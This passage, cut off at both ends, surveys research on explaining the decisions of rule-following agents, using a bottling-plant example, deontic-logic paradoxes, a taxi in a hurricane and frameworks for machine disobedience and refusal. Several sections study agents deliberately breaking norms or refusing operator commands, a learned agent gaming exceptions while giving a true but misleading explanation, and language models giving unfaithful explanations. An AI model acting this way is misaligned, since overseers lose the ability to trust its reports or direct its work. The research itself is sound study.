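Engineers also need to translate in the other direction, from a written requirement to a formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses large language models for this. The models also produce a brief explanation of how each part of the formula corresponds to the requirement, so that people without training in logic can check it. If the formula is wrong, the operator will be given the wrong rule even when a program translates the formula accurately into a clear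 explanation.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) raises a more basic objection, using a paradox inspired by real-life norms to argue that temporal logic may be unsuitable for expressing them. A formula with G describes something that always happens, whereas an obligation can remain in force when somebody breaks it. Kasenberg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the obligation outside the formula. The violation cost makes breaking the rule undesirable, and the translator adds the word "must".

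*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that a user can give a new rule by saying "you must" or "you must not". But telling it "you may leave the store" only deletes an existing ban on leaving, so the robot has no recorded permission to cite afterwards.

The user can also ask what the robot would have done under different rules. If the user supposes that the robot need not bring everything home, the robot answers that it would simply have left the store. The command "make it so" then makes the rule change permanent. An operator could use the same feature to ask what the plant agent would have done without the withdrawal rule. Making such a change permanent is riskier, because new rules automatically take priority over old ones. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove rules and making some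 moral rules impossible to remove.

### An agent that cannot admit a mistake

The method assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that the agent knows what that outcome will be, and that the agent has found the best possible course of action. Under these assumptions no alternative can be better than what the agent did, so the program does not consider "another action would have been better" as an answer. The robot can admit that it broke a rule, for example by failing to bring home the watch, but never that it should have done something else.

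Checking for better alternatives would catch an error in the agent's planning but not in its model or information, because the agent also uses both to judge the alternatives. For example, if the level sensor reads too low, the agent predicts that the station will misfill the next bottle too, and tells the operator that cleaning the valve would have broken more important rules.

Kasenberg and colleagues based their planner on *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which handles actions with uncertain outcomes. Their explanations do not account for this uncertainty, because they compare the agent's actions with a single alternative, and one alternative can lead to many different outcomes. If a well-chosen action turned out badly, the program would also have to explain the bad luck.

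The computation can also become very slow because the planner tracks the status of every rule, and each added rule can double the number of situations. Ten rules can multiply that number by 1,024, and twenty by more than a million. A rule that counts objects becomes a separate rule for each object, so even the three rules for 20 bottles could be too many without shortcuts. The evidence that the method helps people is also indirect, since an 89-person study of the robot's answers mainly compared ways of wording them.

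### Dropping the assumptions

Other methods don't assume that the planner finds the best plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn the user's foil into a constraint, plan again with the same planner and show the user both plans. The user has a reason to accept the original if the new plan is worse, and was right to be suspicious if it is better. The user can keep adding constraints and may end up rejecting every plan the planner offers.

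To find out which questions such a system has to answer, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action. The operator's question about stopping the station instead of cleaning the valve belongs to the next most common type, with 35. Their method covers about 90% of the questions. It judges plans by a general measure, by default how long they take, so engineers would have to build the plant's norms into that measure. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) compares two plans by which is shorter, safer or closer to what people prefer, and also doesn't focus on norms.

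Winikoff's method for BDI agents avoids replanning. A BDI agent's plans form a tree in which each goal branches into the ways of achieving it. The method finds the point at which the agent's action and the foil diverge, and removes reasons that apply to both. If the user doesn't name a foil, it combines the explanations for all the possible ones. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations kept growing, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full version had more than about ten reasons. This method would suit the plant agent, which already works from a library of plans. But it would explain only why the agent chose its action, not what would have happened under the foil.

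Other work deals with uncertainty about the world. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let a user draw an alternative route for a robot searching for a target in an unknown location. Finding the target earns 500 points, and visiting a place the user has marked earns 3. In one case, after the robot found the target, the user could see that a more direct route would have scored 334 instead of 270.

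The robot had still chosen well, because it could not have known where the target was. Averaged over every possible location, with early finds counting for more, its strategy scored 0.73 for finding the target, compared with 0.30 for the user's route. Because the target was worth 500 points, that is a large advantage. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the robot, since it can change course when it detects something, while the user's route is fixed.

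*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes bad decisions from bad luck. It counts a bad outcome against an action only if another action would have avoided it and was less likely to cause such an outcome. In the paper's example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the company chooses the research and fails, it has nothing to regret.

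*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (October 2026) comes closest to letting an agent admit a mistake. Its logic counts violations both according to the facts and according to what the agent believed. When the agent doesn't know something relevant, the logic uses the worst case. For example, if staying put certainly breaks a norm of cost 1 and moving may break one of cost 2, staying is better given what the agent knows, even if moving would have turned out to be harmless.

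With both counts, a program could tell the operator that stopping the station was the best choice given the sensor's readings but the wrong one given the actual volumes. The program would need to get those volumes from another source.

### Explaining whether a plan is ethical

So far, the designers have decided which rules matter most. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, let the user choose a moral principle and ask whether a plan is permissible under it. Designers first give every action and fact a value, u, which is negative if it is bad. The value of a situation is the sum of the values of its facts. A plan is permissible under each principle if it meets the following condition:

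- Deontology: no action in the plan is bad in itself, so u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a.
- Utilitarianism: no reachable situation is better than the one in which the plan ends, so u(end) ≥ u(s) for every reachable situation s.
- Do no harm: no action in the plan causes a bad fact that is still true at the end.

Krarup and colleagues use the trolley problem as an example. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. The deaths of the five have a value of −5 and their survival +5. For the one person, the values are −1 and +1. Doing nothing totals −5 + 1 = −4 and pulling the lever totals 5 − 1 = 4, so utilitarianism permits only pulling the lever. The do-no-harm principle permits only doing nothing, because pulling the lever causes a death. Deontology permits both, because neither action is bad in itself.

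Suppose a planning system facing the trolley problem recommends leaving the lever alone, and its supervisor asks why, choosing do-no-harm as the principle to apply. The system looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the principle. It finds none, so it drops the principle, builds a plan that includes pulling the lever, and explains that this plan is impermissible because it would cause one person's death, whereas doing nothing would not cause the deaths of the other five. The supervisor then asks again under utilitarianism, learns that pulling the lever is permissible because it saves more lives, and decides to pull it.

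Unlike the shopping robot, this system can lead a user to a better plan than its own. But users can keep trying principles until one permits what they already wanted to do. An operator who is behind schedule might choose whichever principle makes a misfilled bottle acceptable.

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people to test the explanations online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's judgment about pulling the lever, with an explanation based on one of the principles. Half of the explanations also covered the alternative of doing nothing. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

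Participants who had read the utilitarian explanation were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing the man. The robot had called pulling the lever permissible under both utilitarianism and deontology, so participants must have learned something from its reasons beyond its verdict. Explaining the alternative as well made no statistically significant difference, possibly because people worked it out for themselves. Every participant received an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations improved predictions compared with seeing only the verdict.

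### Finding the goals that conflict

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that answers "why not?" without presenting a whole alternative plan. The method looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest achievable. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the match and the cooking are both in the evening. If the parent asks why the plan doesn't include cooking, the answer is that it conflicts with the match. If a goal conflicts with nothing in the plan, the answer is that the parent can add it without giving anything up, which means the plan could have been better.

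Fouilhé and colleagues collected the types of question from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Users can ask why a goal is missing, how to achieve it, or what they would lose by insisting on it. Goals can be temporal, such as never taking the children shopping, so engineers could write some of the plant's rules as temporal goals. The operator could then ask how to finish the six late bottles on time and learn which rules prevent it.

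A language model turns the user's question into a formal one, separate algorithms find the plans and conflicts, and the language model puts the result into English. In a test with 131 people, those who used the language model scored about the same on a planning task as those who chose from fixed questions and got standard replies (20.8 against 20.5, out of 27), but they asked half as many questions and found the explanations more helpful.

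The model, GPT-4.1-mini, which is weak by current standards, interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. In some of its errors, it answered without consulting the algorithm that computes the conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the results were correct. An operator would have trouble noticing a skipped computation or a wrong summary, because an answer the model made up could read as smoothly as one based on the plant's rules.

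## Explaining decisions when norms conflict

Norms conflict when an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. Suppose the order at the bottling plant is urgent. The rules require the plant agent to finish urgent orders on time, and also to stop any station that has misfilled five bottles in a row. If the other station can't finish the order alone, the agent has to break one of these rules. The shopping robot would settle the conflict by ranking the norms, and the ranking would explain why it followed one rather than the other. But the operator may also need to know whether the norm the agent didn't follow still applied. If the deadline stopped applying, nobody has done anything wrong. If it still applied and the agent missed it, the plant may owe the customer compensation.

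### Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations

An exception stops another norm from applying in certain circumstances. It then defeats that norm, and an agent that acts against a defeated norm violates nothing. A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the repair shop's duty to work for free after missing its deadline, also applies only in certain circumstances, but it leaves the original norm in force. Van der Torre (2022), in *Deontic Explanations*, shows the difference with three rules for holiday cottages:

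1. Cottages must not have fences.
2. Any fence that a cottage does have must be white.
3. Cottages by the sea may have fences.

Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation and rule 3 is an exception, which gives these results:

| Cottage | No fence | White fence | Fence of another colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | No violation | Breaks rule 1 | Breaks rules 1 and 2 |
| By the sea | No violation | No violation | Breaks rule 2 |

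An inland owner who paints the fence white complies with rule 2 but still has to pay any fine for breaking rule 1. "The fence is white, as rule 2 requires" would be a true explanation in both places, but inland it would leave out the violation of rule 1.

At the bottling plant, the permission to flush a valve between orders is an exception. A rule that a station must set aside every bottle it misfills would be a contrary-to-duty obligation. Setting aside the bottle with 183 ml would comply with this rule, but the bottle would still count towards the limit of five.

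### The gentle murderer

Standard deontic logic cannot handle rules like the one about white fences. The philosopher James Forrester showed this in 1984 with a norm for murderers: do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently. Let O mean "it is obligatory that", k "Smith kills Jones" and g "Smith kills Jones gently". The argument runs as follows:

1. O¬k: Smith must not kill Jones.
2. k → Og: if Smith kills Jones, he must do it gently.
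3. g → k: killing gently is still killing.
4. k: Smith kills Jones.
5. Og: Smith must kill Jones gently (from 2 and 4).
6. Ok: Smith must kill Jones (from 3 and 5).

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that the last step relies on the logic's theorem that if one thing implies another, an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second. Smith is now obliged both to kill Jones and not to kill him. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory in this logic. A program that used it could conclude, for example, that Smith must also rob a bank.

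The problem comes from how the logic defines an obligation. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. Nobody kills anyone in an ideal world, so this definition gives no guidance on how a murderer should act. The logic needs to rank the options, with not killing as the best, killing gently as worse and killing brutally as the worst. The norm about gentleness can then mean that killing gently is better than killing brutally, without implying that either is acceptable.

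Another solution is to reject one of two inferences that van der Torre lists, the step to line 5 or the step to line 6. Without the first, a program could store the norm about gentleness but never tell murderers, the only people who need it, that it applies. Without the second, the program could not draw some harmless conclusions, such as that a station required to fill and cap a bottle must fill it. Ciabattoni's *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* starts from logics designed for conditional obligations and adds an operator that allows the first inference. The aim is to answer questions such as "Why does this norm apply?"

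Treating the norm about gentleness as an exception to the ban on killing would also be a mistake. Many systems resolve a conflict between two norms by applying the more specific one. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) uses the gentle murderer to illustrate the danger of this approach. "If you kill, do it gently" is more specific than "do not kill", so it would override the ban, and Smith would have violated no norm. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* avoids the contradiction with a program in which every killing is gentle. But that program cannot describe a brutal murder, so it cannot explain which norms the murderer broke.

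### The Normative Narrator

Neufeld and van Berkel, in *Normative Narrator*, describe a program that can represent both exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. It works alongside a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent may break norms whenever this pays, so the narrator checks the available actions before the agent chooses one. It uses three sets of statements:

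- The fact base contains what would be true if the agent took a particular action in the current situation.
- The knowledge base describes how the environment works, for example that moving north from position (0, 0) leads to (0, 1).
- The norm base contains the constitutive and regulative norms. The user supplies these and can attach an English sentence to each for use in explanations.

A solver called deolingo combines the three into an answer set for each action. The answer set contains the facts and obligations that would hold if the agent took that action. The narrator then counts the violations, where O(p) means that p is obligatory and F(p) that p is prohibited:

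- Viol(a) = the number of cases where O(p) holds but p does not, plus the number where F(p) and p both hold.

The agent may choose only from the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain, the agent chooses among them using its learned preferences, and the narrator does not explain that choice. The narrator can also be used during training. The agent may then choose any action, but is punished if another action would have caused fewer violations.

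The narrator can use values to settle ties. Each norm promotes a value, such as safety, and the user ranks the values. If several actions have the lowest count and each breaks at least one norm, the narrator favours the action that does not break the norm that promotes the highest-ranking value.

Its explanations have two tiers, an idea taken from the philosopher Ralph Johnson's theory of argument. The first tier gives the reasons for each action: the plain facts, the facts that follow from constitutive norms, the obligations and the number of violations. The second explains why the reasons for the alternatives were not enough. It traces each fulfilled or broken obligation back to the facts that triggered it and, if there was a tie, compares the values.

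### A taxi in a hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel tried this on a simulated taxi that picks up passengers and drops them off. They added rain that can develop into a hurricane, and these norms:

- A hurricane counts as an emergency.
- The shelter counts as a safe place, and so does home unless there is a risk of flooding.
- In an emergency, the taxi must be at a safe place. If it is not, it must head towards one.
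- With a passenger on board, the taxi must be at the destination. If it is not, it must head towards it.
- In an emergency, the taxi may be away from the destination.

The duties to head somewhere are contrary-to-duty obligations, meaning they apply when another duty is violated. A taxi that has just picked up a passenger cannot already be at the destination, so it immediately violates the duty to be there and must then head there.

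After training the agent for 2 million steps, Neufeld and van Berkel ran it for 100 episodes with the narrator and without it:

| Measure | Without the narrator | With the narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations: not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations: not heading for a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Average violations: not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
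| Average violations: not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The average total number of violations fell from about 20 to 14, but the taxi delivered far fewer passengers. It sometimes waited at a safe place for so long that the episode ended before it could finish the trip. A taxi that shelters from hurricanes should make fewer deliveries, so the norms account for some of the drop in deliveries. An operator who saw only the delivery rate might think the taxi was broken.

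To illustrate the explanations, Neufeld and van Berkel imagine a passenger who asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi goes west towards the shelter, and the passenger wants to know why. For this example they removed the permission to be away from the destination, so that the norms would conflict:

| Norm | Go east | Go west |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Broken | Broken |
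| Head for a safe place | Broken | Kept |
| Be at the destination | Broken | Broken |
| Head for the destination | Kept | Broken |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |

Because of the tie, the narrator compares values. Going east promotes duty but opposes safety, going west does the reverse, and safety ranks higher. The passenger can also follow the trace from the obligation to be at a safe place back to the emergency, and from there to the hurricane.

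With the permission restored, the taxi would still go west, but for a different reason. The two norms about the destination would not apply during a hurricane, so going west would break one norm and going east would break two. Without a tie, the explanation would not mention values. The taxi would no longer be breaking its duty to the passenger for the sake of safety, as in the first explanation, because it would have no such duty at the time.

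Neufeld and van Berkel give only this example and report no test with people. It is still unknown whether a passenger would understand or accept the explanation.

### When counting favours the worse action

Suppose the engineers gave the plant agent a narrator. The agent has to choose between stopping the station and keeping it running to finish the urgent order. These invented norms apply, and the engineers rank accuracy above punctuality and punctuality above efficiency:

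| Norm | Value | Stop the station | Keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no bottles to a station with five misfills in a row | Accuracy | Kept | Broken |
| Fill every bottle within tolerance | Accuracy | Kept | Broken |
| Finish urgent orders on time | Punctuality | Broken | Kept |
| Leave no station idle for more than ten minutes | Efficiency | Broken | Kept |
| Divide the work evenly between stations | Efficiency | Broken | Kept |

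If the plant had only the first three norms, stopping the station would break one and running it would break two, so the agent would stop it. With the norm about idle stations added, each action breaks two. The narrator then uses the values to break the tie and still favours stopping, because accuracy ranks highest. But once the engineers add the norm about dividing the work, stopping breaks three norms and running breaks two. There is no longer a tie, so the narrator doesn't use the values. The agent runs the station, and the plant sends out more underfilled bottles because of two minor norms about efficiency.

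The operator would correctly learn that running the station broke fewer norms. The count alone would not show that it gives an uneven workload the same weight as a bad bottle, though an operator who read the list of norms might notice.

The taxi has the same weakness. If it also had to follow the passenger's directions, going west would break a fourth norm, and the taxi would drive into the hurricane. The result also depends on how the engineers divide requirements into norms, since a requirement written as two norms can count twice. The shopping robot avoids the problem because it never breaks a higher-priority norm to satisfy lower-priority ones.

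### Letting a permission defeat the weaker norm

The engineers could instead write a permission that overrides the weaker norms. Neufeld and van Berkel's language has default obligations, which apply unless there is a permission to the contrary. Suppose the engineers write the last three norms in the table as defaults and add a permission that applies when a station has misfilled five bottles in a row. It allows the plant to finish an urgent order late, leave that station idle and divide the work unevenly. Stopping the station would then break no norms, while running it would still break two.

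This makes more work for whoever writes the rules. Each minor norm needs a permission for every serious norm it might conflict with, so 10 serious norms and 30 minor ones could require 300 permissions. Anyone who adds a minor norm later has to write its permissions too. If they forget, the program will give no warning and may choose a different action.

Neither a norm about urgent orders nor one about failing stations is more specific than the other, so letting the more specific norm win would not resolve this conflict. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) lets specific norms override general ones, but every sentence becomes derivable when specificity cannot resolve a direct conflict. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) instead uses a general axiom that cancels the obligation to do the less preferred of two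 conflicting actions. The engineers then need to state only which action they prefer.

Removing the weaker obligation can keep other obligations from taking effect. Suppose the plant must notify the customer whenever it violates the deadline for an urgent order. If a permission has defeated the deadline, there is no violation, so nobody notifies the customer. To prevent this, the engineers would have to make the notice depend on the late delivery itself. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation*, an agent is free of the weaker obligation only if it complies with the stronger one. A plant agent that kept the failing station running and still missed the deadline would therefore have violated both norms.

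### Facts that could change the answer

In defeasible logic, the engineers rank the rules themselves. A defeasible rule normally leads to its conclusion, but a stronger rule can prevent this. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, use rules about lending:

- Nobody may engage in credit activities.
- Someone with a credit licence may do so. This beats the first rule.
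- Someone under a ban may not. This beats the second rule.
- Someone who is insolvent is under a ban.

Suppose a person has a licence but is insolvent. They may not lend, because insolvency leads to a ban and the ban rules out lending. Di Florio and colleagues define a normative explanation as a minimal set of arguments that justifies the conclusion, so the explanation here doesn't mention the licence. If the person asks why the licence made no difference, a program needs to go beyond the minimal explanation.

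An explanation is stable if discovering more of the facts that the rules mention could not overturn it. Insolvency is a stable explanation of why someone is not allowed to lend, because no rule lets an insolvent person lend. If we know only that someone has a licence, the explanation of why they are allowed to lend is not stable, because they could turn out to be insolvent.

This could help the bottling operator decide what to check. Suppose one rule stops a station after five recorded misfills, and a stronger rule keeps it running if the level sensor is faulty. The explanation "five recorded misfills" is unstable because a fault in the sensor would overturn it. If the operator tests the sensor and records that it works, the explanation becomes stable. A program could therefore recommend testing the sensor before dismantling the valve.

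Deriving a conclusion from such rules is fast, but Di Florio and colleagues found that checking stability is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. A stable explanation can also be wrong, because the definition allows for new facts but assumes that the existing facts are true and the rules stay the same. If the engineers have no rule about faulty sensors, the explanation will be stable even when nobody has tested the sensor.

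### "Why this, despite that?"

Van Berkel and Straßer, in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, deal with the norm that lost. Their dialogues begin with a question of the form "Why X, despite Y?", where X is an obligation and Y is one that seems to conflict with it. A dialogue succeeds if it contains all of the following:

1. An argument for X, with an answer to every objection.
2. An argument for Y that is incompatible with the argument for X.
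3. An argument that defeats the case for Y, again with an answer to every objection.
4. A defence of X that is consistent with the attack on Y.

In one example, Billie ought to help her neighbours. If she goes, she must tell them that she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she must not tell them. She doesn't go, and she asks a robot why she must not tell them, despite her duty to tell them. The robot cites the rule that people who don't go must not tell. Billie argues that she must tell, because she ought to help and people who help must tell. The robot replies that she isn't going, so the duty to help cannot be used to decide what she should do now.

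The reply settles what Billie should do, but it could give her the impression that she did nothing wrong by staying at home. The duty to help is unusable for this decision, yet she has still violated it. Van Berkel and Straßer list this as the first of five open challenges, since a good explanation should make clear whether the conflict involves an exception or a contrary-to-duty obligation. Another challenge is that the person may see a conflict where none exists. The robot should then show that the two claims are compatible.

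Their model does not yet include rankings of norms or permissions. Suppose the operator asks why the station must stop, despite the duty to finish the urgent order. Without a ranking, each norm gives a reason to set the other aside. Under the more lenient of the model's two standards, the program could defend either stopping the station or running it. Under the stricter standard, it could defend neither. The operator would then at least know that the written norms do not settle the matter.

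The dialogue also requires a lot of work from the operator, who has to supply the argument for Y and show that it conflicts with X. An operator standing beside an idle station would probably want the program to do this.

### What the norms are for

The operator could also ask about the purpose of the norms. In Van der Torre's example, a park bans bicycles. The first explanation is that bicycles count as vehicles, which the park bans. If someone asks "why?" again, the answer is that the ban promotes road safety.

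Value-based argumentation, a method from research on AI and law, settles conflicts between norms by considering the purposes they serve. Each argument for an action cites a value that the action promotes. An objection defeats the argument only if the objection's value ranks at least as high. For example, British drivers must keep to the left, which promotes safety and keeps traffic moving. If a parked car blocks the lane, a driver who obeys the rule has to wait behind it. When nothing is coming the other way, the driver can move to the right and pass safely. The driver could also pass by using the pavement, but that might endanger pedestrians. The values therefore help the driver decide both whether to break the rule and how.

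In the earlier case, the bottling plant's customer accepts bottles from 180 ml upwards. If all five misfills held more than that, the written rule would still require the plant agent to stop the station, even though the rule's purpose, protecting the customer from bad bottles, would no longer require it. An agent that could reason about values could keep the station running and explain why. The Normative Narrator could do this only if the count of violations happened to produce a tie.

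The weak point of explanations based on values is the ranking of those values. Two drivers who agree on all the facts may decide differently because one cares more about saving time. A simple ranking also ignores amounts, so if accuracy ranks above speed, a tiny loss of accuracy would outweigh a delay of several days. But if the operator disagrees with a decision, an explanation based on values can show that the disagreement is about what matters, not about the facts or the wording of a rule.

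An operator about to dismantle the valve would probably gain most from knowing which facts could overturn the decision. Explanation through dialogue is better suited to answering a particular objection, and explanation by reference to values is better suited to deciding whether a rule needs to change. This comparison is based on how the methods work, because neither Di Florio and colleagues nor van Berkel and Straßer tested their explanations on people.

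### Defending a deliberate violation

An agent that breaks a norm on purpose may have to defend its decision to whoever enforces the norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call an intentional violation disobedience and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | The agent's defence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No justification | Impose the sanction and review the monitoring |
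| Norm exception | The taxi speeds because a passenger has a medical emergency | A justification | Record the violation but waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a platform bans, to promote breast cancer checks | An explanation of why the rule should change | Impose the sanction and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | None | Impose the sanction and exclude the case from reviews of the rule |

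Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues use "justification" narrowly to mean a reason why the agent should not receive a sanction. In their scheme, excuses apply only to unintentional violations.

Their "norm exception" differs from the exception for cottages by the sea because it removes only the sanction. The speeding taxi has still violated the speed limit. In their design, the norms determine what counts as a violation, and a separate enforcement policy determines when to waive the sanction. This would avoid the side effect of a permission at the bottling plant. The urgent order would still count as late, so the customer would still receive a notice, but the plant agent would not be punished.

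The agent cannot avoid a sanction just by claiming an emergency. The enforcer must check that the justification is relevant, that it fits the agent's account of events and that no reliable evidence contradicts it. If the justification fails, the enforcer usually treats the violation as direct disobedience. A filling station that spilled liquid to relieve dangerous pressure therefore has good reason to keep the pressure readings. If new evidence emerges, the enforcer can reclassify the violation but must record the change.

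Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues also describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey, adapting a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker. The agent compares its options in pairs and uses two kinds of weight. The justifying weight, JW(A ‖ B), measures how strongly its reasons support choosing A rather than B. The requiring weight, RW(A ‖ B), measures how strongly they count against choosing B rather than A. The agent then applies two tests:

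- A is acceptable against B if JW(A ‖ B) ≥ RW(B ‖ A).
- A is required against B if RW(A ‖ B) > JW(B ‖ A).

In one example, an activist compares posting banned images openly with obeying the ban. The reasons for posting have a weight of 8 and those against it 3, so posting is acceptable. The reasons for obeying have a weight of 4 and those against it 5, so obeying is unacceptable and posting is required. If fear of losing the account raised the weight of the reasons for obeying from 4 to 5, both options would be acceptable and neither would be required.

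A supervisor could learn from an explanation based on these weights whether the agent considered the violation necessary or merely acceptable. If it was acceptable but not necessary, the supervisor could ask the agent to comply next time, since complying would not go against the agent's reasons. But the weights are only illustrative, and Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues give no method for choosing them. They have not evaluated the design empirically, and they assume that the enforcer never makes a mistake.

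### Refusing an operator's command

An agent may also have to explain why it will not do what its supervisor tells it to. Suppose the operator, worried about the urgent order, tells the plant agent to put the station back into service, and it refuses. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons for every refusal and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others:

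| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | What the machine should provide |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | A record of what it tried and what happened |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes | A safety analysis |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings | No | A safety analysis |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | A safety analysis |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The norms it would break and the reasons for those norms |
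| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Details of its other responsibilities and their priority |

The operator can accept a risk to themselves but not one to a colleague working nearby. To override a machine's refusal, the operator has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the refusal is based on a norm, they also have to discuss it with the machine first.

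A user can override a machine's refusal to do something illegal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues reason that machines are above all tools for carrying out people's wishes, so a person who understands the violation and accepts liability should be able to order it. In their example, a passenger forces a taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. If the turn endangered other road users, it would also be unsafe for the surroundings, and the passenger could not override the refusal.

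The plant agent's reason for refusing therefore determines what the operator can do. The operator can override a refusal made because the station would underfill more bottles, and take responsibility for the bottles, but cannot override one made because hot liquid might spray onto a worker. A refusal meant to protect the pump falls between these two cases, and Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues note that who owns the machine also matters.

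Suppose an agent refuses a request because a faulty sensor reports a leak of hot liquid. The operator can see that the floor is dry but has no power to override a refusal that protects other workers. If the agent names the sensor in its explanation, the operator can have it checked and the false reading corrected. The agent would then have no reason to refuse, so nobody would need to override it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues offer their scheme as a sketch and leave the design of an agent that could follow it to future work.

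## Whether the stated norm really drove the decision

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the decision, and plausible if it seems reasonable to its recipient. An explanation can be one without the other. In an earlier example, an overdue heater inspection was a plausible reason for stopping a filling station, but the real cause was a bug. The literal trace of a valve cleaning, which starts with a failure to update records, is faithful, but an operator would find it strange. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, warns that a plausible explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

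Engineers can read the code of a rule-based agent to see what produced a decision. Nobody can read a language model this way, so researchers rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two standards of faithfulness for robots that reason in words before acting. Mechanistic faithfulness means the stated reasoning causes the action, and researchers can establish it only by intervening in the reasoning, whereas they can judge behavioural faithfulness from recorded reasoning alone.

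*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. "Five misfills in a row" would meet this standard, because it lets the operator predict when the other station will stop. But a reason can help with prediction without being the cause. If every station with five misfills also had an overdue heater, the overdue heater would predict the stops just as well.

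### Three kinds of agent

How much of a decision a norm can explain depends on how the agent decides:

| Agent | What a norm-based explanation covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Derives its decision from norms | The steps from the recorded facts to the decision | Whether the facts are true, and why the engineers chose these norms |
| Learns its behaviour, while a norm module limits its options | Why the module allowed some actions and not others | Why the agent preferred one of the allowed actions |
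| Language model that receives written rules and explains itself | Possibly the whole decision, possibly none of it | Any influence that the model does not mention |

The plant agent derives its decisions from norms. The same program compares the number of misfills with the limit of five and makes the decision, so a trace recorded during that comparison is faithful. The explanation is no longer guaranteed to be faithful if a separate component writes it afterwards.

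Even a faithful trace explains only why the plant agent stopped the station, not why the valve agent misjudged the flow. No norm specifies what the valve agent's estimate should be. The tolerance norm makes an error in the estimate a problem but doesn't cause the error. To find the cause, the operator needs the estimate, the data behind it and a measurement of the actual flow.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a learning agent that works under advisors, which use explicit arguments to determine whether a norm applies. People can inspect the advisors' arguments, but not what the agent has learned. If the norms allowed a learned plant agent either to stop a station or to clean its valve, they would not explain its choice. The Normative Narrator's filter also leaves choices between permitted actions unexplained. Neufeld and van Berkel add that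 an agent sometimes learns to break a norm now to avoid more violations later.

Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms, for example by creating the conditions for an exception. On the bottling line, the ban on opening a valve with no bottle beneath it doesn't apply during a flush, so an agent might learn to start a flush whenever it was about to spill liquid. The explanation "The station was flushing, so there was no violation" would be true, but it would leave out that the agent had started the flush because of the exception.

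A language model generates both its decision and its explanation as text, and nothing forces it to apply a rule in either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose booking tools accept any correctly formatted command. If the model overlooks a written rule against cancelling a certain reservation, the cancellation goes through without an error message. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the process that generates the explanation, which a model explaining itself does not do. Its explanation may still be faithful, but finding out requires an experiment.

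### What language models leave out

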